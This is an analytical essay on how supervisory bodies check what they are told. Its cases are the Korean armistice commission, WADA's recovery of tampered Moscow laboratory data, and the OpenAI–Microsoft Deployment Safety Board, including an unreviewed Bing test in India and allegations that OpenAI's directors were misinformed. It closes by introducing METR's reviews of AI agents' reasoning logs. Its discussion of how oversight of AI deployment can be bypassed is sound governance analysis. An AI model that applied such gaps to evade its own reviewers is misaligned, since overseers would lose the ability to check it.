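The better-known dispute was over the airfield at Uiju. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command requested an inspection because it had intelligence that the North had smuggled in jet fighters packed in containers after the armistice. Smetánka quotes minutes, dated the same day, of a secret meeting at which a Chinese officer, Bi Ti Lun, told the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates to dispute the need for an inspection and gain time while his side made preparations. The team arrived on the afternoon of 14 October, inspected the airfield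 but not the surrounding area, and found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the flight log to find out whether the fighters at the base had been there since the war, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovaks then proposed a joint report saying that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, so the Military Armistice Commission received no report.

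At the next secret meeting on the matter, the Czechoslovak delegate complained that the Chinese and North Koreans had more than 46 hours and could have cleared the airfield of everything except bombed-out planes. The minutes of these meetings are better evidence of collusion than any Western complaint because the participants kept them for their own use, but they do not establish when the fighters arrived.

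Some historians have replied that Sweden and Switzerland protected the UN Command's interests in much the same way. Smetánka rejects this based on the Czech files, which are unlikely to reveal secret Swiss or Swedish dealings. But other evidence supports him. The Swiss and Swedes at first agreed to Polish and Czechoslovak requests for wider inspection in the South, and in 1955 they refused to leave the commission when the United States pressed them to. Zala and colleagues give a less flattering explanation of why the Swiss so often sided with Sweden. They argue that the Swiss felt obliged to keep the vote even because Poland and Czechoslovakia always voted together.

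### The end of inspection

By April 1954 Sweden and Switzerland were questioning whether the commission should continue. That August the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates to Beijing and told them to keep the commission going, so that the blame would fall on the Americans if it collapsed. He also told them to improve relations with the Swedes and Swiss and keep them busy. In September all four delegations signed their first joint report on troops and weapons.

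South Korea wanted the commission to leave. Around the new year, South Korea's chief of police advised the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave "peacefully" because he could not guarantee their safety. By September 1955 only six port teams remained, three on each side. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 25, 1956* (1956) records that Sweden was negotiating with China about moving these teams into the demilitarized zone. The UN Command lost patience during the negotiations.

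On 31 May 1956 General Robert Gard announced that the UN Command would "provisionally suspend" the commission's work in the South for as long as the other side remained in default, in the words of the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*. The UN Command later defended the suspension as the right of a party to a contract when the other party breaks it. Gard said that the northern side had submitted 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while his own command had submitted 1,969 in the same period. The totals prove little, because an army that replaces fewer weapons will file fewer reports. The lack of any mention of aircraft is more suspicious, but only if there is already reason to believe that aircraft were arriving.

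Gard also claimed that the UN Command had cooperated fully with inspections, which Real's report contradicts. The armistice allowed amendments only by mutual agreement, and Jonsson counts the suspension as a violation. The commission asked for an agreed withdrawal but did not get one. On the evening of 8 June it received a letter ordering the southern teams out the next day, and by 12 June every team, including the northern ones, was back at headquarters. The commission had been inspecting for almost three years, but Real wrote that it probably could not have decided, on the evidence it had, whether the UN Command's reasons were sound.

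The ban on new weapons lasted another year. On 21 June 1957 the UN Command suspended it too, until the military balance was restored and the northern side showed that it meant to observe the armistice. The UN Command argued that its units had been left with obsolete equipment while the North rearmed unchecked. The northern side said it had brought in nothing from abroad and accused the United States of turning South Korea into a nuclear base. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had announced in May that atomic warheads would go there. Jonsson reports that when American officials discussed whether to drop the clause in 1955, they found it hard to prove the northern violations they alleged. Eight days after the suspension, the UN Command stopped reporting on weapons. The commission was soon evaluating only troop figures, which it could no longer check at the ports.

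### Would a majority vote have helped?

Lee thought the commission suffered from having no referee. A fifth member with a casting vote could have sent the team to Uiju sooner and then approved a report, which might have recorded the fighters at the base and the commander's refusal to show the log. Such a report would have been useful because the refusal was itself evidence.

The Swedish and Swiss members could make their complaints known without an official finding by the commission. Under the armistice, an individual inspector could submit a report, although it counted "as information only", and the commission had to forward its teams' reports before evaluating them. In May 1954 the Swedish and Swiss members wrote to the Military Armistice Commission that the supervisory commission could not work as its founders had probably intended. The supervisory commission's deadlock prevented these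 complaints from becoming official findings, which would have gone to the Military Armistice Commission, made up of five officers from each side.

A tie-breaking vote would have made no difference at Manpo, because the train's cargo matched its paperwork and the inspectors had nothing to disagree about. A larger commission would have confirmed the same figures.

The armistice named the five ports where inspectors were stationed, so a commander who had read it would bring in weapons elsewhere. If Grafström's hundred sites were all the places where one side could bring in weapons, he would have 95 others to use, and the chance of an official finding would be zero under any voting rule. Majority voting would make a difference if a smuggler chose a site at random. A shipment would then pass an inspector 5% of the time, and if deadlock suppressed half of the findings, majority voting would raise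 the chance of an official finding from 2.5% to 5%.

The joint report of September 1954 comes closest to a test. The members finally agreed because China had changed its tactics, but Jonsson doesn't describe a matching improvement in what they could see. In 1956, Real still found that the inspections were becoming more routine and less surprising.

Better records would probably have helped break the deadlock, while a vote would have done less to improve the records. At Uiju the members disagreed about a date. If the commission had had a genuine flight log, the Czechoslovak members would have had to dispute a written entry. Without one, they could freely propose their own version. The log could have been forged, and the commission would then have needed a second source, such as Chinese railway records, which it had no right to demand.

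### A channel of contact

The commission continued after its inspections ended, and both sides came to value it. Colonel Tore Wigforss, a Swedish delegate in 1957, argued that it restrained a potential aggressor by keeping a neutral presence where any new war would begin. His successor, Sven Tilly, reported that northern officers had repeatedly told him in private that only the commission was preventing another war. After North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations helped arrange unofficial contacts between the two sides, according to Tomek.

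The *Pueblo* episode is the most persuasive part of this case because it involves a specific action by the delegations. The praise is harder to weigh, since South Korea became friendlier to the commission in July 1957, within weeks of the suspension that freed the South to rearm, and Wigforss thought that the North valued the commission partly as a propaganda platform. Jonsson concludes that the commission helped to secure the peace, while Smetánka thinks that the question of how much it contributed is "better left unanswered". American troops and a defence treaty also helped to deter a new war, and nobody can say how the armistice would have fared without the commission.

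A channel of contact can work without accurate records, but only if both sides want it. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the Czech Republic take over Czechoslovakia's seat, and in 1995 it forced the Polish delegation to leave. According to the Swedish Armed Forces, Poland kept its membership and still sends officers about twice a year. Five Swedish and five Swiss officers remain at Panmunjom, south of the line. Their duties include inspecting guard posts and observing military exercises in the South, according to the Swiss Armed Forces (2023).

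## The World Anti-Doping Agency and the Moscow laboratory data

Unlike the Korean commission, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in sport, obtained a second set of records for comparison. In October 2017, a whistleblower gave it a copy of a Moscow laboratory's database. Fifteen months later, WADA collected the laboratory's own version and compared the two.

WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law, founded in 1999 and run jointly by governments and the international sports movement. Both have representatives on its highest governing body, the Foundation Board, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms commitment to clean sport at WADA Foundation Board meeting*. The Olympic Movement matches what governments pay, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). A two-thirds majority of the board can amend the World Anti-Doping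 Code, a common rulebook that sports federations and national anti-doping agencies accept by signing. The Russian agency, RUSADA, signed in 2008. Many of the organisations that WADA monitors therefore belong to, or depend on, the governments and sports bodies that run it.

### Results at second hand

WADA gets most test results from other organisations. A national agency usually collects the samples, and a WADA-accredited laboratory analyses them and enters the results in WADA's online database. The laboratory keeps a fuller record in its own system. If its staff report a failed test as negative, WADA cannot tell from its own database that the athlete failed.

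The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which later judged the Russian case, summarised how the Moscow laboratory hid doping. If the first screening of a sample suggested a banned substance, a go-between gave RUSADA the bottle number and got the athlete's name. The deputy sports minister then ordered the laboratory to "quarantine" the sample or to "save" it. If he chose to save it, the laboratory stopped its analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and falsified the entry in its database. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the conspirators also passed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and replaced the urine.

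In December 2014, a German television documentary described systematic doping in Russian athletics. In May 2016, the Moscow laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, told the American press about the state's role in the doping. Richard McLaren, whom WADA appointed to investigate, confirmed the main allegations that year but could not get the laboratory's server data.

### Penalties before and after April 2018

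In November 2015 WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with the Code and suspended the laboratory's accreditation. Other organisations mostly decided the consequences for Russia. For the 2016 Olympics, the International Olympic Committee let each sport's federation judge which Russian athletes the findings implicated. In December 2017 it suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, fined it $15 million and let untainted athletes compete as "Olympic Athletes from Russia". In a legal note on the case, WADA (2021) wrote that before April 2018 it had no proper legal basis to pursue the doping scheme itself.

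A new compliance standard took effect on 1 April 2018. Under it, an independent committee reviews the evidence against a signatory and recommends penalties, and WADA's Executive Committee decides whether to propose them. If the signatory objects, CAS decides. The penalties can bar a country from hosting major championships and exclude its officials, flag and athletes from them. A signatory is liable even if its government caused the breach, because otherwise any government could shield its national agency by interfering with it.

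RUSADA argued that it had never agreed to these terms. The CAS panel found that RUSADA had consented by its conduct. It also considered strong WADA's argument that a signatory could not stay in the system without objecting and then deny that the rules bound it. WADA had thus gained the power to impose penalties through a contract rather than a statute, but it still could not compel anyone to produce records. The Moscow laboratory was a sealed crime scene under Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers to the president.

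### Getting the data out of Moscow

The whistleblower's copy covered samples from January 2012 to August 2015. It contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had never reported to WADA or followed up. A suspicious screening result does not prove doping, because a laboratory still has to confirm it. WADA required access to the raw measurements behind each result and to the stored urine as a condition of RUSADA's return to compliance.

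Russian officials refused access in November 2017, saying the samples were evidence in a criminal investigation. WADA could suspect that Russia was hiding something, but an athlete cannot be convicted on suspicion of a country, so the suspicion put little pressure on Russia to open its files.

In September 2018 the Russian sports minister offered access, but only after reinstatement. WADA reinstated RUSADA on 20 September on condition that WADA receive the authentic data by 31 December, and classed this condition as critical under the new standard. Dawn reports that WADA credits the conditional reinstatement with getting it the data. That is plausible, because WADA had spent almost a year demanding the data before reinstatement and had received nothing. The conditional reinstatement also gave whoever controlled the laboratory nearly four months to prepare.

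WADA's experts eventually left Moscow with more than 23 terabytes of data, and in April 2019 the Russian authorities sent 2,262 stored samples. CAS described what happened on the laboratory's computers around the time of the visits.

| Date | WADA's team | Activity on the laboratory's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | In Moscow, but unable to agree on access | System clock set back to 2015; deletion of at least 450 database backups; free disk space overwritten with zeros |
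| 1–9 January 2019 | Not yet back | Deletion of 19,982 files and folders; an older version of the database put in place of the current one; deletion of the 2008–2011 databases |
| 10 January | First day of copying | Deletion of 101 instrument sequence files and 137 PDFs |
| 16 January | Still copying | On a second server, clock set back to 2015, one disk formatted and free space on another overwritten |

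Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them, so specialists can often recover them. Filling the free space with zeros destroys these contents, and setting back the clock makes new changes look old. The disguise was imperfect because on 8 January someone trying to restore the correct date confused the day with the month and set the clock to 1 August 2019.

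The laboratory's system administrator admitted much of this in a written statement and called it routine maintenance. Russian experts added that he had deleted the backups to free disk space, but about 93% of the disk was already free. A Kaspersky report that RUSADA itself filed found no sign that the databases had been unstable. RUSADA did not make the administrator available for cross-examination, and the panel rejected his account. The panel considered it implausible that anyone would do such work without telling WADA just before a visit arranged to preserve evidence.

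### Comparing the two copies

According to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *WADA Compliance Review Committee recommends series of strong consequences for RUSADA non-compliance* (2019), hundreds of suspicious results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the version that WADA collected in Moscow. The most striking differences were in messages that laboratory staff had sent each other through the database.

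In August 2019 the Russian side drew WADA's attention to these messages, some of which seemed to show Rodchenkov and a colleague extorting money from athletes. WADA's experts compared the Moscow version with the whistleblower's copy. Three messages differed in content, ten appeared only in the Moscow version and 25 only in the copy. In the copy, one message from July 2013 was a brief note from one chemist telling another that he would soon hand something over. In the Moscow version, the message with the same number had a different sender and recipient. Its sender described an existing scheme to make samples look dirty and collect "bonuses" from athletes and their trainers, and proposed letting a colleague in on it. In one of the 25 messages missing from the Moscow version, a person who later became a key witness against Rodchenkov told a colleague what time of receipt to write in a sample's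 custody record.

RUSADA objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. WADA had withheld some of its files to protect a confidential witness, and RUSADA's expert argued that the whole analysis depended on assuming the copy was genuine.

The panel concluded that WADA had proved a breach without the copy. The serial numbers of the three altered messages did not match their dates. Deleted logs that WADA's experts recovered from the Moscow data still contained the original wording. One replacement text was too long for the original's space, so the database had stored part of it elsewhere. The experts dated the changes to between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019. Test results had also changed. For example, recovered backups from 6 and 9 January showed that a Russian athlete's testosterone ratio from 2013 had fallen to a level that was not suspicious.

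The panel then used the recovered logs to judge whether the copy was genuine. WADA had held the copy since October 2017, more than a year before the alterations, and the copy's text matched fragments in the deleted space of the Moscow disk. If the copy was a fake, someone must have planted the same fake on a disk inside a sealed laboratory. RUSADA's expert suggested that the whistleblower might have done this, but nobody in the case had claimed it, and he could offer no other explanation. The panel concluded that the copy was genuine and relied on it for the ten invented messages and the 25 deleted ones.

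The second copy was therefore decisive early in the case, though it did not win the case alone. WADA imposed its demand for the data after receiving the copy, and Sports Integrity Initiative reports that investigators began in July 2019 from inconsistencies between the two databases. The copy showed them what should have been on the disk. When the Russian side pointed to the staff messages that August, the investigators could compare them with an earlier version and did not have to rely only on traces of tampering in the Moscow data.

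### What a second copy is worth

The arithmetic of the 200 files shows how much such a list can help. With eight of the ten incriminating files gone, reading 20 files gave an inspector only a 20% chance of finding a breach. Suppose instead that the inspector already holds copies of 20 of the original 200 files, picked at random, and checks whether the party can still produce them. The chance that all eight removed files lie outside those 20 is

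180/200 × 179/199 × … × 173/193 ≈ 0.42,

so the inspector notices at least one removal 58% of the time. With copies of 100 files, the figure is 99.7%. The inspector also learns which file to ask about, and the party has to explain why it is gone.

The party must not know which files the inspector has, or it will delete only files the inspector lacks. The inspector's copy must also come from a source the party does not control. In October 2019 the Russian sports ministry gave WADA another source of data, a drive containing database backups said to come from the administrator's computer and a virtual server. The backups contained the invented messages, and WADA's experts found that somebody had altered the data in the days before the handover. RUSADA did not rely on the backups in its defence.

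A copy also cannot restore data that staff falsified before the copy existed, or data from outside the dates it covers. The whistleblower's copy started in January 2012, so it could not show what the deleted database for 2011 had contained.

### Athletes and penalties

WADA selected 298 athletes for investigation. AP (2020) reported that it found signs of manipulation in the files of 145 of them. WADA's investigators thought the tampering had "materially prejudiced" their ability to pursue those cases, according to Inside the Games, though a source close to WADA expected some to be salvaged.

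The results have been better than that warning suggested, partly because specialists recovered much of the deleted data. By April 2026 the investigation had led to 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes, according to The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). Weightlifters accounted for 107 of the cases and track and field athletes for 93. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, called it the most successful investigation in anti-doping history. The CAS panel said that because of the deletions it will never be possible to know how many cheats escaped, so nobody can work out what share of the guilty the investigation caught.

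In December 2019 WADA's Executive Committee unanimously proposed four years of penalties. These would have barred Russia from hosting major championships or flying its flag at them, and its athletes could have competed only as neutrals, after showing that the affair did not implicate them. RUSADA would also have paid a fine of up to $100,000. RUSADA disputed the proposal and WADA took the case to CAS, which on 17 December 2020 upheld the finding of non-compliance but cut the period to two years. CAS kept the penalties for the Olympics, Paralympics and world championships and dropped them for the Youth Olympics and some other events.

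The panel agreed that the breach "could hardly be more serious", but it insisted on judging for itself whether the penalty was proportionate, and it worried about punishing a new generation of athletes. WADA complained that the award did not fully explain why the panel reduced the penalty. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings on manipulation but chose not to challenge the award.

CAS also ordered RUSADA to do everything possible to find the authentic data. According to Inside the Games, RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over the laboratory's data. That was probably true, and it shows the limits of holding a national agency liable for its government's acts, since the rule let WADA penalise an agency that could not produce the records.

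RUSADA is still non-compliant. *У ВАДА больше нет претензий к законам России*, published in the Russian sports daily Sport-Express, reports that in November 2026 Bańka accepted that Russia's amended sports law now met the Code. He said that RUSADA must still pass an audit and that the war made it hard to send auditors to Russia.

### The Chinese swimmers

Between 1 and 3 January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive a total of 28 times for trimetazidine, a heart drug banned in sport. China's national agency, CHINADA, concluded that food from a hotel kitchen had contaminated the swimmers, although nobody located the source. It cleared them without provisionally suspending them, according to Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA*. WADA reviewed the decision between 15 June and 31 July, judged contamination the most likely explanation and did not appeal.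 Two of the swimmers won gold medals in Tokyo that summer. The public learned of the tests more than two and a half years later, according to Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case*.

WADA needed independent evidence about the kitchen. It already knew about these positive tests, so a second copy of the laboratory's results would have added little. The timing of the tests is consistent with a shared meal, but also with a team that had taken the same drug. WADA could appeal, unlike the Korean commission, which could only report. But CHINADA's decision reached WADA five months after the tests, when fresh evidence from a hotel kitchen would have been very hard to find.

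When the case became public in 2024, American officials accused WADA of a lack of transparency, and WADA appointed Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. In his *Investigation Report* (2024), Cottier found that WADA had worked "autonomously, independently and professionally" (quoted in SwimSwam, *Final report finds China did not apply all rules*) and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He also criticised WADA for not challenging CHINADA over the procedures it had skipped (Business Recorder, *Investigator backs WADA's handling of Chinese swimmers case*, 2024) and called WADA's silence "curious" (AFP, *Independent report clears WADA in Chinese swimmers case, adds rules need strengthening*, 2024). WADA's Executive Committee later approved reforms based on his findings.

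The review is decent evidence that WADA did not favour China, although WADA chose the reviewer and did not publish his appendices. It is much weaker evidence about how the drug got into the swimmers. Cottier based his conclusion about WADA's conduct on "the information in the file", and finding that officials handled a file properly does not establish that the account in it was true. CHINADA (2024) nevertheless said the report made clear that this was a case of group contamination.

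### Unpaid dues and the demand for an audit

The United States has withheld its WADA dues since 2024, under Presidents Biden and Trump. A law Trump signed in February 2026 blocks payment until external anti-doping experts and independent auditors show that WADA's governing bodies "are operating consistent with their duties" (quoted in AP, *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*, 2026). Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, called such an audit elementary and asked what WADA was afraid it would reveal (Lrytas, *Už olimpinės širmos*, 2026).

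In the Hindustan Times article *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*, WADA rejects conditions on dues, saying that governments agreed at its founding that dues would be unconditional and that there would be chaos if each set its own terms. It also points to its annual audit by an accounting firm, its internal auditor and its accredited compliance programme. A check of the accounts would not show whether WADA was right to accept the hotel-kitchen explanation, so the Americans are asking for something WADA has not provided. But WADA's objection to conditions is also reasonable, because it oversees American sport as well as Chinese, and a government that pays only when an audit satisfies it gains some influence over the body that oversees it.

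The American member lost his seat on WADA's Executive Committee after the United States refused to pay its dues, because WADA's rules bar countries that do not pay from its top decision-making panels. By November 2026 the United States owed $11.4 million. Russia had not paid its dues either, which it blamed on banking sanctions. Because the Olympic Movement matches government contributions, an unpaid American bill of about $4 million could cost WADA $8 million, or 14% of its 2027 budget of $56.3 million. According to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026), Bańka described WADA as financially very stable in February, but by November its risk committee saw its finances as its biggest risk. WADA has already reduced its research funding.

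A Mile A Minute reports that at the same November meeting, the board restricted the role of host countries' anti-doping agencies in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at their own Olympic and Paralympic Games.

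## The OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board

A whistleblower gave WADA a second set of records to compare with the Moscow laboratory's. A former employee also reported the best-known breach of the safety arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft, but he was repeating what colleagues had told him, and Microsoft denied the breach.

OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft, its partner since 2019, builds products on those models and supplied the data centres where OpenAI trained them. Their joint Deployment Safety Board was unusual because it oversaw the same two companies that ran it.

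### What needed the board's approval

Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021. In October 2023, both companies described the board to the British government, which was about to host a summit on AI safety. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The board did not consider whether to train a model.

A model that crossed the threshold was supposed to go to the board before its first release, or before one of the companies built it into a product. Staff at the two companies wrote the review papers, which described how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. The papers could cover adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran a further review of its own products.

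Much about the board is not public. Neither company's description gives its members' names, the threshold, how the board reached decisions or what would happen if a partner released a model without approval. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for the threshold and the decision process. They also asked for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when somebody else could overrule the veto.

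The companies gave different accounts of what the board had reviewed. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first eligible deployment, while Microsoft claimed reviews of "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both could be right if the board reviewed other models between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and that October. But a Microsoft spokesman said in 2024 that a "predecessor" of the board had approved GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with either document.

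OpenAI would have struggled to enforce a veto against Microsoft, even though the board had the power to approve releases. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it shared the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Microsoft also owned the servers, so it could have run those models without the board's approval. OpenAI could have complained, or perhaps held back its next model, but it was training its models on Microsoft's computers.

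### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India before the safety board had approved the test. This version used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. These facts count as documented because Microsoft eventually admitted them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made the claim in June 2024 in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Warren and Trahan's letter of 8 August cited Microsoft's admission that the tests had. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places the admission after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, but the letter shows that Microsoft had made it almost two years earlier.

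The rest of the story comes from reporting, some of it second-hand. Kokotajlo said that the joint board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that the board did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the product more widely. The New Yorker's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of their account, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told them that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

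Part of Shaw's reply depended on what "release" means. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with approval. If "release" means a public launch, a trial on some users in one country may not count, and a company could tell itself that no review was due. The hometown plans had a similar problem with the word "placement". But an unreviewed model posed the same risks to Bing users in India whether Microsoft called it a test or a launch.

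Microsoft's denial worked for a while. In a newsletter article that same week, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Platformer told readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would probably be disappointed, since Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint and Microsoft denied it. This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, because Microsoft ran the servers and had the best evidence of which model had answered Indian users' searches. Even some OpenAI employees believed, but did not know, that it was GPT-4.

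Kokotajlo also took a financial risk by speaking. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or lose the equity they had earned. He refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the requirement and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. If he had signed, the public might not have learned of the test until much later. In its 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft's long account of how it tested Bing's chatbot before a "limited release preview" does not mention India.

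### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's directors were a separate group from the joint board. They governed the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. They could dismiss Altman, but they relied heavily on him to learn what the company was doing.

The Indian test breached OpenAI's main release procedure, but one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to the New Yorker. This does not prove that he hid it, because the magazine also reported that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders at the time, so he may not have known. However, somebody at OpenAI had apparently advised against the test, so the warning may have come from staff who did not tell the leaders.

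Another director, Helen Toner, got further by asking for documentation. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner requested the records and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes this account from Farrow. If the account is accurate, her request was an easy and effective check. Altman's assurance concerned a specific decision that should have been recorded in writing, so the directors could test it without judging the model or his character.

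The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, rests on sworn testimony from a lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, brought the suit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Dupré describes the board as internal and does not name the model. McCauley's testimony identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, but the only source for that testimony here is a news report reposted on SarkariForms. According to the report, she said Altman was dishonest about the model's launch and the legal department's position.

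The threshold for review was based on capability, so GPT-4 Turbo, as a successor to GPT-4, was presumably above it too. It was still reasonable to ask whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a new review, because the board had already examined GPT-4 and reviewing every minor variant would overload the board. But skipping the review required an exemption from someone with the authority to grant one. Murati's evidence suggests that a remark from the chief executive could be treated as an exemption until a colleague doubted it.

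Her testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation because lying under oath is a crime. But she now runs a competing AI company, and a message or memo from the lawyers would be better proof of what they had decided than her belief about Altman's honesty.

Altman and OpenAI have answered mostly in general terms. Altman testified in court that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and to control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), but Musk's motives have no bearing on whether the lawyers had cleared a model. OpenAI's spokeswoman responded to Kokotajlo and his colleagues in 2024 by saying that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". About the exit agreements, Altman wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have", in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). He might say the same about the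 missing approvals. If that were true, he would not have lied, but the directors would have been just as badly informed.

The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said they could no longer believe what he told them because he had repeatedly withheld information and misrepresented what was happening at the company. He returned as chief executive within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The directors had real enforcement power, but they could not keep him out when staff and investors wanted him back.

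### Why approval on paper was a weak check

The joint board could review only what the companies sent it. Suppose they plan 20 launches, of which four are dangerous. They send 18 to the board and release two of the dangerous ones without review, calling one a test and the other a minor update. A board that never makes a mistake will stop two of the four dangerous launches, and its files will show 18 correct decisions. A careless board that reviews all 20 launches but wrongly approves one in four of the dangerous ones will stop three on average.

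The skipped launches are also unlikely to be random, since a team that expects awkward questions has the most to gain from avoiding review. Better papers or stricter standards would not help with these cases. The board needed a list of every place where a model above the threshold was running, to check against its approvals. In the Indian case, that list would have had to come from Microsoft's servers. OpenAI could have made the list a condition of handing over the weights, though nothing public indicates that it did.

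The directors had a different problem, because the news reached them through the man they were supervising. They could have reduced it by making Toner's request routine. If directors ask for the documents behind one assurance in five, chosen at random, a single false assurance will escape 80% of the time. Ten false assurances will all escape with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

so an executive who makes a habit of them will probably get caught. The calculation assumes that the documents are genuine and that he cannot predict which ones the directors will request. It also covers only what he chooses to tell them. No amount of checking his assurances would have revealed the Indian test, because he gave none about it.

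### The Safety and Security Committee

In December 2023 OpenAI changed how safety reports reached its directors. ETV Bharat reported that a new Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from different parts of the company, would send its reports to the company's leaders and directors at the same time. The leaders would decide on releases, but the directors could reverse their decisions. This was a sensible change because the directors no longer relied on the chief executive to pass the reports on, although the reports still came from people who worked for him.

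OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, in May 2024, according to Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, chaired the committee at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of three other directors who led it with him, so he helped review his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, gives the committee authority to delay a major release until the company has resolved its safety concerns.

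The joint board received papers from staff at two companies, while the committee depends mainly on staff at one. OpenAI's safety teams test the models and the advisory group assesses the results. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards could not be developed further. This rule covered training, which the joint board never oversaw, but the company's own staff assigned the risk score. If the committee waits for their reports, it can delay a release that staff have flagged, but it will probably let through any release they haven't.

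Employees with concerns can also use an anonymous hotline that OpenAI introduced in March 2024. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the directors and whether anyone had been punished for making one. The answers would be better evidence of how much the committee can see of the company than a description of its powers.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, obtained commitments before allowing the change. The committee would remain under the nonprofit and could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. Its chair would not sit on the board of the for-profit company. OpenAI can rewrite an internal policy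 at will, but it may be taken to court if it breaks a promise to an attorney general. The attorney general would first have to find out about the breach, and the commitments do little to create a second set of records. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that some legislators want more, and that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October 2026 to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

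The joint board seems to have disappeared from public accounts. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) described who took part in its safety decisions, listing the advisory group, the company's leaders and the directors, but not the joint board. Its February 2025 update also leaves the board out. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's own review of every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service. The companies may have closed the joint board, let it lapse or just stopped writing about it.

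### The panel on artificial general intelligence

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached artificial general intelligence, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Artificial general intelligence means roughly an AI system that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Some of Microsoft's rights under the companies' contract depended on whether OpenAI had reached it, which gave OpenAI an interest in making the claim and Microsoft an interest in disputing it.

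This arrangement has an advantage over the joint board, where both companies wanted to launch products. Microsoft stands to lose money if OpenAI makes a false claim, so it has good reason to demand the evidence. But the panel would review a model only after OpenAI declared it generally intelligent, so a dangerous model would escape review if OpenAI never made that declaration. The panel would also rule on what the model could do, not on whether it was safe to train or release. The companies have repeatedly renegotiated their partnership, so the 2025 agreement does not establish that the panel still exists or that they ever appointed anyone to it.

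## METR's 2026 reviews of company records

The safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft shared worked from papers written by the two companies' staff. In 2026 METR, an outside organisation, read some of the material behind such papers, including logs in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had written out their reasoning.

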